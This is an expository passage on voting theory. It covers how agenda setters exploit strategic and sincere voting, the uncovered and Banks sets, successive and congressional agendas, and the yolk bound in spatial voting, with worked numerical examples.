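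In the four-policy example, W(z) contains only y, so a backward agenda gives the setter y at best. With the same preferences, a forward agenda gets her x if voters are strategic and w if they are sincere. Shepsle and Weingast similarly argued in the abstract of their 1981 paper that one learns little about a majority-rule institution by studying majority preferences alone.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) presents an earlier model in which the agenda has a single proposal. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters accept or reject in a referendum. If they reject it, the law determines the budget. The official knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass. She has what Romer and Rosenthal call monopoly power, because nobody else can offer the voters an alternative.

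Suppose, for example, that the median voter would like a budget of 100, that voters prefer budgets closer to their own ideal, and that the budget will be 60 if a proposal is rejected. A proposal just under 140 passes, because the median voter and everyone who wants more than she does are closer to it than to 60. If rejection would leave a budget of 20, a proposal just under 180 passes. If it would leave a budget of 100 or more, no majority will vote for a larger one. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, as long as the status quo budget is below what the median voter wants, a higher status quo never increases the budget the official can get approved, and may reduce it.

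Voters may be better off if the official can impose some taxes without asking them. In the example, letting her spend 60 instead of 20 without a referendum lowers the approved budget from 180 to 140, which is closer to the median voter's ideal. Rejecting her proposal then hurts voters less, so she cannot ask for as much.

Romer and Rosenthal suggest Oregon's school districts as a possible test. Districts there needed annual voter approval only for spending above a statutory limit. The limit was based on a district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% for each year since. It varied widely across districts, and the current school board could not change it, so it provided a status quo largely independent of the district's present spending.

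The threat in a forward agenda with two proposals works in the same way, except that the setter creates the fall-back herself. Romer and Rosenthal's official must take whatever status quo the law provides. A setter who announces y and then z makes z, instead of x0, the result of rejecting y, provided that a majority prefers z to x0.

A forward agenda therefore adds to her power only when majority preferences run in cycles. The policies she can reach with a forward agenda but not with a backward one are those that lose to x0 but beat some z that beats x0, so each forms a three-way cycle with z and x0. There are no such cycles on a single issue where all voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points, because one policy beats another exactly when it is closer to the median. In that case, it makes no difference whether the status quo comes first or last.

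Ali and colleagues argue that forward agendas can arise even in legislatures that put the status quo last, when a legislature passes one bill on a subject and then takes up another before the policy takes effect. Each bill may go through its own backward agenda, but the sequence of bills forms a forward agenda because the bill that passed becomes the default for the next. Their example is the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Congress wrote them so that rates would rise in 2010, then extended them to 2012 before that happened. A setter who could announce two such bills in advance would be in the position that Shepsle and Weingast describe, though this interpretation assumes that the legislature has time for both and that she can commit to bringing the second.

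### Covered policies that a setter can still reach

The theorem concerns only policies that the status quo, x0, covers, so it does not limit a setter to the uncovered set. She may still be able to reach a policy outside that set if the policy that covers it is not the status quo, because she can leave the covering policy off the agenda.

In the budget referendum, for example, the median voter's ideal budget of 100 is a Condorcet winner, so it is the only member of the uncovered set. Yet with a status quo of 60, the official obtains a budget of almost 140. A budget of 100 would easily beat her proposal, but nobody can put it to a vote.

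Suppose the initial default in the four-policy example is y instead of z. The setter's favourite, w, is still outside the uncovered set because z covers it. But y does not cover w, because w beats x, which beats y. The setter therefore announces w and then x.

If y stays at the first vote, x will defeat it, because voters 1 and 2 prefer x. If w passes, it will defeat x, because voters 1 and 3 prefer w. So the first vote is in effect a choice between x and w, and voters 1 and 3 vote for w. Voter 3 votes against y, her favourite, to avoid x, her last choice. The outcome is w, which every voter likes less than z, even though they all voted strategically and foresaw how the later vote would go.

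In this example, whether the setter can get her favourite policy, w, depends on the default. If the default is w, she can leave it in place. If it is x, she can propose w alone, since w beats x. If it is y, she can use the agenda just described. Strategic voting keeps her from w only when the default is z, the one policy that covers w.

The backward method gives a more general explanation. Each proposal that does not keep its own entry loses to a later entry, as does x0 when it does not survive, and the outcome beats every other entry. So for every other policy on the agenda, the outcome either beats that policy or beats a third one on the agenda that does. The outcome is therefore uncovered among the policies on the agenda. When the setter gets w from y, those policies are w, x and y, which form a three-way cycle, so none of them covers another.

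The status quo, x0, has a special place in the theorem because the setter can never leave it out. Whatever else she proposes, x0 must not cover the outcome. She can avoid a comparison with any other policy by not proposing it.

If someone else could add z to her list, w would no longer be the outcome. Putting z before w, or between w and x, would make z the outcome. Putting it last would make y the outcome, because strategic voters would reject both earlier proposals and y beats z. If the agenda must include every available policy, no covered policy can be the outcome, whatever the default.

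The uncovered set itself can also limit outcomes when no single person sets the agenda. McKelvey (1983), in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change*, showed that strategic voting leads to outcomes in the uncovered set when a legislature's agenda arises within the process. Outcomes also fall in the uncovered set when two candidates compete in a large electorate and when members of small committees cooperate. A setter who controls a fixed agenda faces only the weaker limit that x0 imposes.

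## How the rules of the agenda change the bound

Shepsle and Weingast's bound assumes an amendment procedure and a setter who can leave any policy except the status quo off her list. Committees and legislatures often use other rules. Some restrict the setter further, while others let strategic voters reach policies that the status quo covers.

### Agendas that must include every policy

Banks found exactly which policies can win when the setter may choose the order of the votes but must include every policy. His theorem uses sets of policies among which majority preferences contain no cycle, so the policies can be ranked with each one beating all those below it. He calls such a set a chain. We call it a *ranked chain* to distinguish it from a chain of majority defeats, in which each policy need only beat the next. A ranked chain is *maximal* if adding any other policy would create a cycle.

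A policy wins under some agenda that lists every policy if and only if it is at the top of a maximal ranked chain. These policies make up the *Banks set*.

The proof works back from the last vote. The policies that keep their own entries form a ranked chain with the outcome at the top, because each beats every later entry. No policy can beat the whole chain, since it would then have kept its own entry and been part of the chain. Any policy that can join the chain must therefore rank below the outcome, so the outcome also heads a maximal chain.

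Conversely, take a maximal ranked chain and put its members at the end of the agenda, from top to bottom. When we work backward, each member keeps its own entry. Every other policy loses to at least one member, since otherwise it could join the chain at the top, so it takes the entry of the next policy on the list. The outcome is therefore the top member of the chain.

In Banks's five-policy example, x4 beats x3 and x5, and x3 beats x5. Neither x1 nor x2 can join this chain, because x1 forms a cycle with x4 and x3, and x2 forms one with x4 and x5. So x4 can win, and it does under the agenda Banks writes as (x5, x3, x4, x2, x1). He lists policies from the last vote to the first, so this is the agenda from the previous section, in which x1 was the default and x2, x4, x3 and x5 were the proposals.

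A policy that wins when everything is on the agenda must be uncovered, as the previous section showed. But an uncovered policy need not be in the Banks set. Banks gives an example with nine policies in which one policy, x1, is uncovered but can never win.

In this case x1 beats only x2, x7, x8 and x9. The last three form a cycle (x7 beats x8, x8 beats x9 and x9 beats x7), so a ranked chain can contain at most two of them. Whichever two it contains, another policy beats both, along with x1 and x2. That policy is x4 for x7 and x8, x5 for x7 and x9, and x6 for x8 and x9. So x1 never heads a maximal chain. But x1 is still uncovered, because x9 beats x4, x8 beats x5, x7 beats x6, and x2 beats x3. If x8 beat x7 instead, the cycle would disappear and x1 could win, although the uncovered set would stay the same.

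The uncovered set and the Banks set often coincide. Banks's results imply that they do when the uncovered set has at most three members, and also when it has four and none of them loses to all the others. Feld, Grofman and colleagues showed in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* that the two sets are identical in the spatial model when there are three voters. With more voters, the Banks set is harder to find. *In quest of the banks set in spatial voting games* (Feld, Godfrey and Grofman, 2013) identifies only some areas of the plane that are certain to lie within it.

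Having to list every policy can leave the setter with a much worse outcome. The table shows the best outcome she can get from strategic voters in the four-policy example, where she ranks the policies w, x, y, z.

| Initial default | She chooses the list, default first | Every policy listed, default first | Every policy listed, default last |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | x | y |
| x | w | x | z |
| y | w | y | x |
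| z | x | x | y |

When the default is y, for instance, having to include z costs her w and leaves her with y.

The agenda setter has no influence in the last column. Banks shows that when the status quo comes last, the outcome must head a maximal chain with the status quo at the bottom. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes the same restriction as requiring the outcome to belong to the top cycle among the policies that beat the status quo, unless no policy beats it. In this example, one of the policies that beat the status quo always beats the others, so it wins in any order.

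### Agendas that end with the first accepted proposal

Under a *successive agenda*, complete bills come up one at a time for a yes-or-no vote. The first bill to win a majority takes effect and the voting stops. If every bill fails, the status quo remains. Miller notes that most parliaments in continental Europe use this type of agenda.

Strategic voters again work backward. At the last vote they choose between the last bill and the status quo. At the vote before that, they choose between the bill on the floor and whichever option would win the last vote, and so on back to the first vote. The outcome is therefore the same as if sincere voters had started with the status quo and voted on the bills in reverse order.

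A successive agenda lets the setter use the long chains of majority defeats that strategic voting ruled out under the amendment procedure. In the three-step chain from the previous section, a beats x0, b beats a, and y beats b. Under the amendment procedure, the list y, b, a led to b. Under a successive agenda, passing y ends the voting, so y never faces a. The voters know that rejecting y would lead to b, so a majority passes y.

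In the four-policy example, the setter can get her favourite, w, even when the default is z. She announces the agenda w, x, y. If voters reject w and x, y will defeat z. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so if they reject w, x will pass. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so w passes at the first vote, even though all three voters prefer z to w and know exactly what will happen.

Sincere voters would have done better. Because a voter faces one bill against several later possibilities, sincere voting could mean supporting a bill only if it is her favourite among the policies still available, or supporting any bill she prefers to the status quo. On either definition, w and x fail in this example and y passes. The setter gains from the voters' foresight, because the later proposals influence the first vote only if voters think about them.

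The same trick works in the council example from the first section, where the default was (20, 20) and the setter wanted (50, 50). She announces the four proposals in reverse order, starting with (50, 50), then (−37, −38), (39, −38) and (39, 39). Voters 2 and 3 see that rejecting the first would lead to deep cuts in both services, so (50, 50) passes on the first vote. No fixed amendment agenda could achieve this with strategic voters, because everyone prefers the default to the target, so the default covers it. McKelvey's chains lead from any point to any other when no point is unbeaten, so a successive agenda can lead strategic voters to any point too. But the voters must be able to foresee every step and must believe that the setter would really bring each extreme proposal to a vote.

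Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, showed that strategic voters reach an outcome in the top cycle under a successive agenda. Conversely, if the agenda lists every policy, each member of the top cycle wins in some order. A setter who also chooses which policies to list can reach any policy that a chain of majority defeats links to the default.

No other sequence of yes-or-no votes can take her further. Any such sequence can be drawn as a *binary voting tree*, in which each vote leads to one of two branches and each final branch ends at a policy. On the path back from a final branch that ends at the status quo to the first vote, the expected outcome at each vote either stays the same or changes to a policy that beats it. So the tree's outcome is either the status quo or a policy that beats it through a chain of majority defeats. If the tree includes every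 policy, the same argument applies to each of them, so the outcome must be in the top cycle. It is much harder to determine which rules for choosing a winner can come from voting trees, and Trick's *Small Binary Voting Trees* describes this as a longstanding problem in social choice.

### The agendas that legislatures use

Theorists had shown that strategic voting weakens the setter. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected that these results assume every agenda is an amendment agenda, while Congress often uses other kinds. They used counterexamples to show that the results fail for other agendas allowed by common parliamentary practice, and that the setter has more influence under those agendas even when voters are strategic. They also proved theorems about the limits that remain on the setter's influence.

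Congress's handling of conflicting amendments shows why the objection matters. Horan (2021) explains in *Agendas in legislative decision-making* that when members propose two amendments to perfect a bill, the rules require a vote on the first before the chair can recognise the second. If the two are incompatible, adopting the first rules out the second. The final vote is then between the bill, amended or not, and the status quo. The amendment votes work like a successive agenda, and the final vote is the last step of an amendment agenda.

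Such an agenda can produce a covered policy, even when the policy that covers it is also on the agenda. Suppose the bill is z in the four-policy example and three incompatible amendments would turn it into w, x or y. All four versions beat the status quo. If the amendments come up in the order w, x, y, the votes follow the same logic as before. A majority adopts w at the first vote and passes it at the final vote, although everyone prefers the original bill z to w. An amendment agenda with the same five policies could not end at w, because z covers it.

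Two compatible amendments do not have this effect. The chamber can adopt both, either one or neither, so the bill has four possible versions. The first vote chooses between the pair of versions with the first amendment and the pair without it, and the second vote chooses within the remaining pair. If every version beats the status quo, the outcome beats the other version in its own pair and the winner of the other pair, which beats the fourth version. If some versions lose to the status quo, the outcome beats the status quo, which beats them. In both cases the outcome beats every other policy directly or beats something that does, so it is uncovered. (If every version loses to the status quo, the status quo is a Condorcet winner and stays.) Whether Congress can adopt a covered version of a bill may therefore depend on whether the amendments conflict.

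Horan develops a general theory of these agendas. He calls an agenda *simple* if it has two features. First, the question at each stage depends only on which policies are still possible, not on how the voters arrived there. Second, once a vote puts some policies at risk, the voters settle the contest among those policies before they vote on the ones that were safe. Simple agendas include amendment agendas, successive agendas and the two congressional cases above. Horan finds few exceptions in practice. One is a motion to divide the question, which asks whether to vote on the parts of a bill separately. If it fails, the same outcomes remain possible, but members cannot move it again. Another is the procedure in which Congress considers a bill and a substitute for it side by side, voting on amendments to each before choosing between them.

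The rules for ordering votes also affect how much a setter can choose. Many English-speaking legislatures follow a rule of precedence, under which an amendment comes to a vote before the proposal it amends and before any later amendment to the same proposal. The order of votes therefore depends on how and when members make their proposals. Most European legislatures instead vote first on the proposal furthest from the status quo or the original bill. The Swiss parliament begins with the two conflicting proposals that differ least, puts the winner against the next most similar one, and continues until it reaches those that differ most. When the order depends on the content of the proposals, a setter can choose which proposals to make but cannot freely arrange them, so she may be unable to build the long chains that give a successive agenda its power.

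Horan also proves that the two standard formats put policies late in the order at a disadvantage. When there are three or more policies, an amendment agenda has one policy, the last to enter the voting, that strategic voters choose only if it is a Condorcet winner. A successive agenda has two such policies, the last bill and the status quo. A status quo that comes last therefore survives strategic voting only if it beats everything else on the agenda. In every simple agenda, a winning policy still wins if some voters come to rank it higher. Horan gives an example with five policies in which this fails for an agenda that is not simple.

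### Agendas that several people build

In many committees, any member can make a proposal. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton 2001) studies such committees without specifying who may propose when. The agenda starts with the status quo, and any voter can add a new policy. It can stop growing only if no voter expects an addition to lead to an outcome they prefer. The additions voters expect must also be consistent with this condition. With a finite number of policies, one can work backward from the agendas that already include every policy.

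Dutta and colleagues apply this to the amendment procedure with strategic voting. They call the procedure "voting by successive elimination", although it is not a successive agenda. Voting runs in the reverse order of the proposals, so the status quo comes last. They prove that every equilibrium outcome is one that some complete list could have produced, so it belongs to the Banks set for agendas that begin with this status quo. Under a further condition on what people expect, every policy in that set is an equilibrium outcome.

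To see why, suppose the list would stop at a policy x that no complete list could produce. Adding every remaining policy would then lead to some other policy y. Strategic voting under this procedure never selects a policy when everyone prefers another on the list, so y cannot be worse than x for everyone. With strict preferences, at least one voter therefore prefers y and has a reason to add to the list. The freedom to propose thus has much the same effect as requiring every policy to be on the agenda, even if the final list is short.

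Their example about public projects shows how much this can narrow the outcome. Each of three legislators wants a project for her own district, and all three districts share the cost of whatever the legislature approves. Project 1 is the cheapest and project 3 the most expensive. Each legislator would rather have all three projects than none. The top cycle contains all eight combinations of projects, and the uncovered set excludes only the combination in which project 3 is built alone. Yet the only equilibrium outcome is to build projects 1 and 2.

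Any proposal that defeats the status quo of no projects must include at least two of them. Projects 1 and 2 together beat every other combination that defeats the status quo, because legislators 1 and 2 both get their projects at the lowest cost. If only legislator 3 could make proposals, she could offer projects 1 and 3, which would pass against the status quo. When the others can make proposals too, legislator 2 has a strong incentive to add projects 1 and 2 to the agenda.

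The first proposer may still have an advantage. In another example from Dutta and colleagues, three voters choose among five policies that they all prefer to the status quo.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | First proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1, x3, x2, x4, x5 | x2 | x1 |
| 2 | x5, x3, x4, x1, x2 | x3 | x5 |
| 3 | x2, x4, x5, x1, x3 | x5 | x2 |

The first proposer can get her favourite alternative by proposing a different one. Suppose voter 1, whose favourite is x1, proposes x2, which will then be second to last in the voting order. Only x1 and x3 beat x2, and x1 beats x3, so x1 wins once the others have made their additions. If she proposed x1, x4 and x5 would both beat it, and since x4 beats x5, the outcome would be x4, which she ranks fourth.

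Dutta and colleagues argue that two common rules would not change their main result when voters are strategic. One requires a second member to support each proposal, and the other allows a majority to stop further proposals and vote at once. If a majority prefers the outcome that a further proposal would bring, one of its members will second the proposal and the majority will vote to continue.

David Austen-Smith's 1987 article on "sophisticated sincerity" assumes instead that people make one proposal each in a fixed order. He found that strategic voting then looks the same as sincere voting. Because proposers who look ahead have no reason to offer a policy that is bound to lose, each proposal beats those that come up after it. Whichever policy survives the current vote will then win, so voters who look ahead vote for the one they prefer. An observer therefore cannot conclude from sincere-looking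 votes that the voters are not strategic.

Agenda setters may also have to decide whether to raise an issue at all. Barberà and Gerber (2021), in *Deciding on what to Decide*, use the same equilibrium concept to study a group in which some voters decide which issues to open for debate, and then everyone votes on them. Issues left off the agenda remain unsettled. A setter may hold back an issue she expects to win because of what else might come up if she raises it.

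### Voters who do not know one another's preferences

All these results assume that voters can predict each later vote. Ordeshook and Palfrey (1986), in *Agendas, strategic voting, and signaling with incomplete information*, drop this assumption. Each voter in their model knows her own preferences but only the probabilities of other voters' preferences, and she may learn from how they vote. Ordeshook and Palfrey find that a Condorcet winner can lose, even if nearly everyone on the committee likes it best.

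For example, suppose a committee of five votes on x against y, and then on the winner against z. Each member knows only her own ranking, which is equally likely to be x above y above z, y above z above x, or z above x above y. Those who rank x first value it at 1, y at one half and z at 0.

Members who rank y first are never worse off voting for y in the first round, and those who rank z first are never worse off voting for x, the easier opponent for z. Suppose members who rank x first vote for y. The vote of one such member matters only if the other four split evenly, which means two of them rank z first and each of the other two is equally likely to rank x or y first.

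If x wins the first round, it will beat z only if both of these members rank x first. The probability of that is 1/4, so a vote for x is worth 1/4 to her. If y wins, it will certainly beat z, because she and these two members all prefer y to z. A vote for y is worth 1/2, so she votes for y. Suppose that, by chance, four of the five members rank x first. Then x is the Condorcet winner, but all four vote for y in the first round and y wins.

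Ordeshook and Palfrey also find that non-binding votes such as straw polls can affect the outcome. In the example, the four would have voted for x had they known they were a majority. But a member who ranks z first wants them to vote for x when they are not a majority, so she has a reason to pretend to support x in a straw poll. Whether a poll helps depends on whether members believe its result.

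Ordeshook and Palfrey show that when preferences are uncertain, a setter may also need more than two proposals to reach an outcome. A threat to bring up a second proposal is less effective if voters doubt that the proposal would beat the status quo, and extra rounds can reveal information that changes how they vote.

The Condorcet winner can still be chosen when voters are uncertain. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) studies voters who each hold a private signal, pointing left or right, and whose preferences depend on one another's information. The options include two extreme positions and compromises between them. A procedure similar to amendment voting selects the policy that would be the Condorcet winner if everyone's information were public. Each voter's strategy is a best response whatever signals the others have, so the result does not depend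 on voters' beliefs about one another.

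## How the uncovered set bounds outcomes in spatial voting

Checking Shepsle and Weingast's theorem point by point in a policy space would require comparing the status quo with infinitely many alternatives. When voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points, a geometric bound makes these comparisons unnecessary. A setter who commits to a fixed agenda can move policy only a limited distance from the centre of the voters' ideal points, and that distance depends on the size of a region called the yolk.

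### The yolk

A *median hyperplane* generalizes the median lines from the first section to any number of issues. It is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space and no more than half of the ideal points on either side, so with three issues it is a plane. When the number of voters is odd, exactly one median hyperplane is perpendicular to any given line, and it contains at least one ideal point.

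If all the median hyperplanes meet at one point, that point is a Condorcet winner. Usually they only come close to doing so. To measure how close, John Ferejohn, Richard McKelvey and Edward Packel in 1984 introduced the *yolk*, the smallest ball that touches or crosses every median hyperplane. Its centre, c, is the middle of the voters in the sense of a median, not an average. Its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a Condorcet winner, and is zero when there is one.

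The council from the first section has three voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (60, 0) and (0, 60), the corners of a right-angled triangle. The median lines are the three sides and every line from a corner across the triangle to the opposite side. The yolk is the triangle's inscribed circle, which has its centre at (17.6, 17.6) and a radius of 17.6, and touches the sides at (17.6, 0), (0, 17.6) and (30, 30). Every line from a corner across the triangle must cross this circle, because the circle touches both sides that meet at that corner. No smaller circle can reach all three sides.

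### How far one majority vote can move policy

Let d(x) be the distance from a policy x to c, and suppose that y beats x. On the straight line through x and y, let position 0 be the point nearest to c, with positions increasing in the direction from x to y. Then x is at some position a and y is at a + t, where t is the distance between them.

A voter prefers y to x when her ideal point lies beyond the midpoint of x and y, which is at position a + t/2 in this direction. Since y beats x, more than half of the ideal points lie beyond the midpoint, so the median hyperplane perpendicular to the line does too. But every median hyperplane passes within r of c, so this one meets the line at a position no greater than r. Therefore a + t/2 < r, or 2a + t < 2r.

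By Pythagoras's theorem, d(x)² exceeds a² by the squared distance from c to the line, and d(y)² exceeds (a + t)² by the same amount. Hence

d(y)² − d(x)² = (a + t)² − a² = t(2a + t) < 2rt.

The left side equals (d(y) − d(x))(d(y) + d(x)), and t is at most d(y) + d(x). Dividing by that sum gives d(y) − d(x) < 2r, so y can beat x only if it is less than 2r farther from c than x is. With an odd number of voters, the same argument shows that x beats every policy more than 2r farther from c than x is.

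In the council example, 2r is about 35. Policy started 3.4 from c. The setter's four proposals to sincere voters moved it to distances of 30.3, 59.6 and 77.9, and then back to 45.9 at her favourite policy, (50, 50). Each outward step increased the distance by less than 2r.

### The limit on a fixed agenda

McKelvey used the two-radius rule to bound the uncovered set. Take any policy y more than 4r from c. Since c is at distance zero from itself, it beats y. Any policy z that beats c lies less than 2r from c, so y is more than 2r farther from c than z is, and z also beats y. So c covers y, which means the uncovered set lies within 4r of c.

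The same argument works from any starting point. If the status quo x0 is at distance d from c, it covers every policy more than d + 4r from c, and by Shepsle and Weingast's theorem no fixed agenda can lead there. This also follows from the two-step principle, since a policy that x0 does not cover is at most two majority votes from x0, and each vote moves policy outward by less than 2r.

For r = 0.05 and d = 0.3, the table gives the limits for several procedures, following Feld and colleagues' propositions.

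| Procedure | Outcome is closer to c than |
|---|---|
| One proposal, or any list with the status quo last | 0.4 |
| Fixed forward agenda, strategic voters | 0.5 |
| Seven proposals, sincere voters | 1.0 |
| Eight proposals, sincere voters | 1.1 |

Sincere voters therefore need at least eight votes to reach distance 1.0, because seven fall just short. A successive agenda follows the same chains of majority defeats, so it would also need at least eight bills to take strategic voters there.

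Moving policy toward c is much easier. Feld and colleagues prove that a policy is always closer to c than any policy it covers. The status quo therefore covers nothing closer to c than itself, and the setter can reach every such policy with at most two proposals, whether voters are sincere or strategic. In the example, a fixed agenda can reach every policy within 0.3 of c and none at 0.5 or beyond. Between those distances, what it can reach depends on exactly where the voters are. Miller's *In Search of the Uncovered Set* concludes from simulations with more than about 15 voters that the boundary usually lies between d + 2.5r and d + 3.5r, or 0.425 and 0.475 in the example.

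With only three voters, the limit is loose. On the council, the default (20, 20) is 3.4 from c, so the limit is about 74, far beyond the triangle of ideal points. The default covers the setter's favourite, (50, 50), but she can get close to it by announcing (51, 43) and then (20, −19).

| Policy (roads, schools) | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
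| Default (20, 20) | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| First proposal (51, 43) | 66.7 | 43.9 | 53.8 |
| Second proposal (20, −19) | 27.6 | 44.3 | 81.5 |

If the default survives the first vote, voters 1 and 2 will replace it with (20, −19). If (51, 43) passes, voters 2 and 3 will keep it. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer (51, 43) to (20, −19), so they pass it in the first vote, although voters 1 and 3 like it less than the default. It is 7.1 from the setter's favourite point. With a single proposal, she could get no closer than 14.1, at a point just short of (40, 40).

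Shepsle and Weingast also used three-voter examples in 1984 and suggested that a setter could typically get an outcome at or near her own ideal point. Feld and colleagues object that three voters are a special case, because with more voters the yolk is usually much smaller relative to the spread of ideal points.

### Why long agendas zigzag

Even when voters are sincere, the setter can gain the full 2r only by proposing a policy on the opposite side of c from x. To see why, let θ be the angle at x between the directions to c and to the proposal. The condition 2a + t < 2r then becomes t < 2r + 2d cos θ.

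With r = 0.05 and d = 0.3, a proposal straight through c can be almost 0.7 from the current policy, ending almost 0.4 from c on the other side. A proposal at right angles to that direction must be less than 0.1 from the current policy, so it ends less than 0.32 from c. A proposal directly outward cannot pass at all. To move policy outward as fast as possible, a setter must therefore move it back and forth across the space, farther each time.

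Formal rules or informal norms may prevent such swings by requiring each proposal to be close to the current default. If no step can be longer than s, then by the inequality for squared distances, each vote adds less than 2rs to the squared distance from c. With s = 0.2 in the example, going from 0.3 to 1.0 takes at least 46 votes instead of eight. Feld and colleagues illustrate the effect with r = 1 and steps of at most 6. One vote can move policy from distance 2 to 4, the same as with no restriction, but only from 10 to 10.58 or from 30 to 30.2.

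### How large the yolk is

These limits constrain outcomes tightly only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, prove that in two dimensions the yolk's radius is at most half the radius of any circle that contains all the ideal points. The yolk's radius reaches half only when the voters' ideal points are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Fewer than a quarter of the voters can have ideal points inside the yolk.

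They also prove that adding two voters cannot enlarge the yolk if the line between them crosses it. If a new median line separates the pair, it was already a median line before they joined, so it crosses the old yolk. If the pair are on the same side of a new median line, that line may have shifted towards them from the old parallel one, but not past them. The old median line and the line between the pair both cross the old yolk, so part of the yolk is on each side of the new median line, which must cross it too. If the new voters are all on one side of the yolk, however, it can move a long way.

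*The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk* (Tovey 1990) shows that the radius of the yolk shrinks to zero with probability one as the population grows without limit, provided that the ideal points are independent random draws from a distribution with a clear centre. This means that less than half of the probability lies on the far side of any line that misses the centre. A line some way from the centre would be a median line only if about half of the sample happened to lie beyond it. The probability of this falls exponentially as the sample grows, while the number of lines to check grows much more slowly.

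If a population has no clear centre, the limit on the setter may not tighten as the number of voters grows. For example, if a third of the population holds each of three positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the yolk stays the circle inscribed in the triangle.

Tovey's explicit bound on how fast the yolk shrinks is of little use for a legislature. For ideal points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, it guarantees that the yolk's radius exceeds 0.2 with probability below 0.000064 with 600 voters, but gives no useful guarantee with 100. Simulations give better estimates. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) reports earlier simulations with random points on a square with sides of length 10, where the average radius was 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75 and about 0.175 with 701 to 1,001.

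For normally distributed ideal points with a standard deviation of 1 on each issue, Miller finds an average yolk radius of about 0.11 with 101 voters and slightly under 0.05 with 435. Above roughly 100 voters, the radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. The example above, with r = 0.05, is therefore about right for a legislature the size of the US House of Representatives. With 101 voters, the limit from d = 0.3 would be about 0.74 instead of 0.5.

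Real legislators' ideal points are not normally distributed, because parties form clusters. Miller measured the yolk in a map of the House in 1999–2001 from *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action* (Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened 2004), and found it to be about a tenth as wide as the area that the ideal points enclose. If that area has a radius of three standard deviations, as it roughly would with normal draws, the yolk's radius r is about 0.3, and the limit from d = 0.3 is about 1.5. The setter has far more room with two parties than with the same number of evenly spread voters.

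The parties also determine where the centre is. With two well-separated clusters of nearly equal size, most median lines cross in the gap between them, but at least one runs along the inner edge of the larger cluster. The yolk must also touch that line, so it lies against the majority party instead of halfway between the two. If a few seats change hands and the minority becomes the majority, the yolk jumps to the other party's edge, and the setter's limit moves with it.

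### Computing the yolk

There are infinitely many median lines, so the yolk can't be found by checking each one. McKelvey proposed checking only the median lines that pass through at least two ideal points. There are finitely many of these, and linear programming can find the smallest circle that intersects them all, called the *LP yolk*. Richard Stone and Craig Tovey showed in 1992 that the LP yolk can be smaller than the true yolk, because it can miss some of the other median lines.

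Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, show how poorly the LP yolk can approximate the true yolk. With an odd number of voters in the plane, the true yolk's radius is at most twice the LP yolk's, and the ratio can be arbitrarily close to two. Even in this case, the two centres can be arbitrarily far apart relative to the yolk's radius. With an even number of voters, or with three or more issues, the LP yolk can be arbitrarily small compared with the true one.

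For example, suppose that six voters have ideal points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (2, 0.1), (2, −0.1), (−2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1). The vertical lines through (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both median lines, since three of the six voters are on or to the right of the first and three are on or to the left of the second. A circle that reaches both lines must have a radius of at least 1. But each line passes through only one ideal point, so the short cut leaves them out, and the LP yolk has a radius of about 0.1.

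Using the LP yolk here would put the setter's limit much too low. With an odd number of voters in the plane, doubling the LP radius corrects for this, so 8 times the LP radius can safely replace 4r. But d must still be measured from the centre of the true yolk, which may differ from the centre of the LP yolk. The problem is less serious for large groups, since the LP yolk approaches the true yolk as random voters are added. Miller and Godfrey's experience with odd numbers of voters also suggests that the corrections are usually small. Tovey's algorithm computes the exact yolk in the plane in time proportional to the number of voters to the power 4.5, and later algorithms are faster.

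### Institutions without a single agenda setter

The bound on how far from c a setter can move the outcome grows with the distance between the status quo and c. But McKelvey argues that two-candidate elections, cooperative committees, and legislatures whose agenda arises from the process all produce outcomes in the uncovered set, and so within 4r of c, wherever the status quo lies.

One standard prediction for committees is a *von Neumann–Morgenstern solution*, a set of policies where no member beats another and every policy outside the set loses to at least one member. In the earlier example with four voters, the two lines through the centre of the square form such a set, and the argument given there shows that every member of any such set is uncovered. For three voters, Feld and colleagues identify the only such set as the points where the yolk touches the sides of the triangle. On the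 council, these are (17.6, 0), (0, 17.6) and (30, 30), each a compromise between two of the voters.

McKelvey's argument about elections contained an error. In his model, each candidate announces a policy, and the one whose policy beats the other's wins. Without a Condorcet winner, any fixed announcement loses to some other, so theorists look for an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, where each candidate chooses randomly among several policies. McKelvey noted that announcing a covered policy is weakly dominated, because the policy that covers it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. He concluded that no candidate would announce a covered policy in equilibrium.

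Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (1998), in *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections*, point out that this does not follow. A candidate never chooses a strategy that does worse than another against everything, but may choose one that does worse only against policies the opponent never announces. Suppose that z beats x, x beats y, and y and z tie. If both candidates choose y or z with equal probability, neither can gain by changing. A candidate who switched to x, for instance, would beat y and lose to z equally often. Yet z weakly dominates y, because it does better against x and equally well against y and z.

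McKelvey's conclusion is still correct, and the repair is short when there are finitely many policies. Suppose that in some equilibrium a candidate announces a covered policy x with positive probability, and let y cover x. Because the game treats the candidates alike, there is an equilibrium in which both use this mixture. Now let one of them announce y whenever she would have announced x. She does at least as well against every policy, and she now beats an opponent who announces x, where she used to tie. She therefore gains, so the two candidates could not both have been using this mixture in equilibrium.

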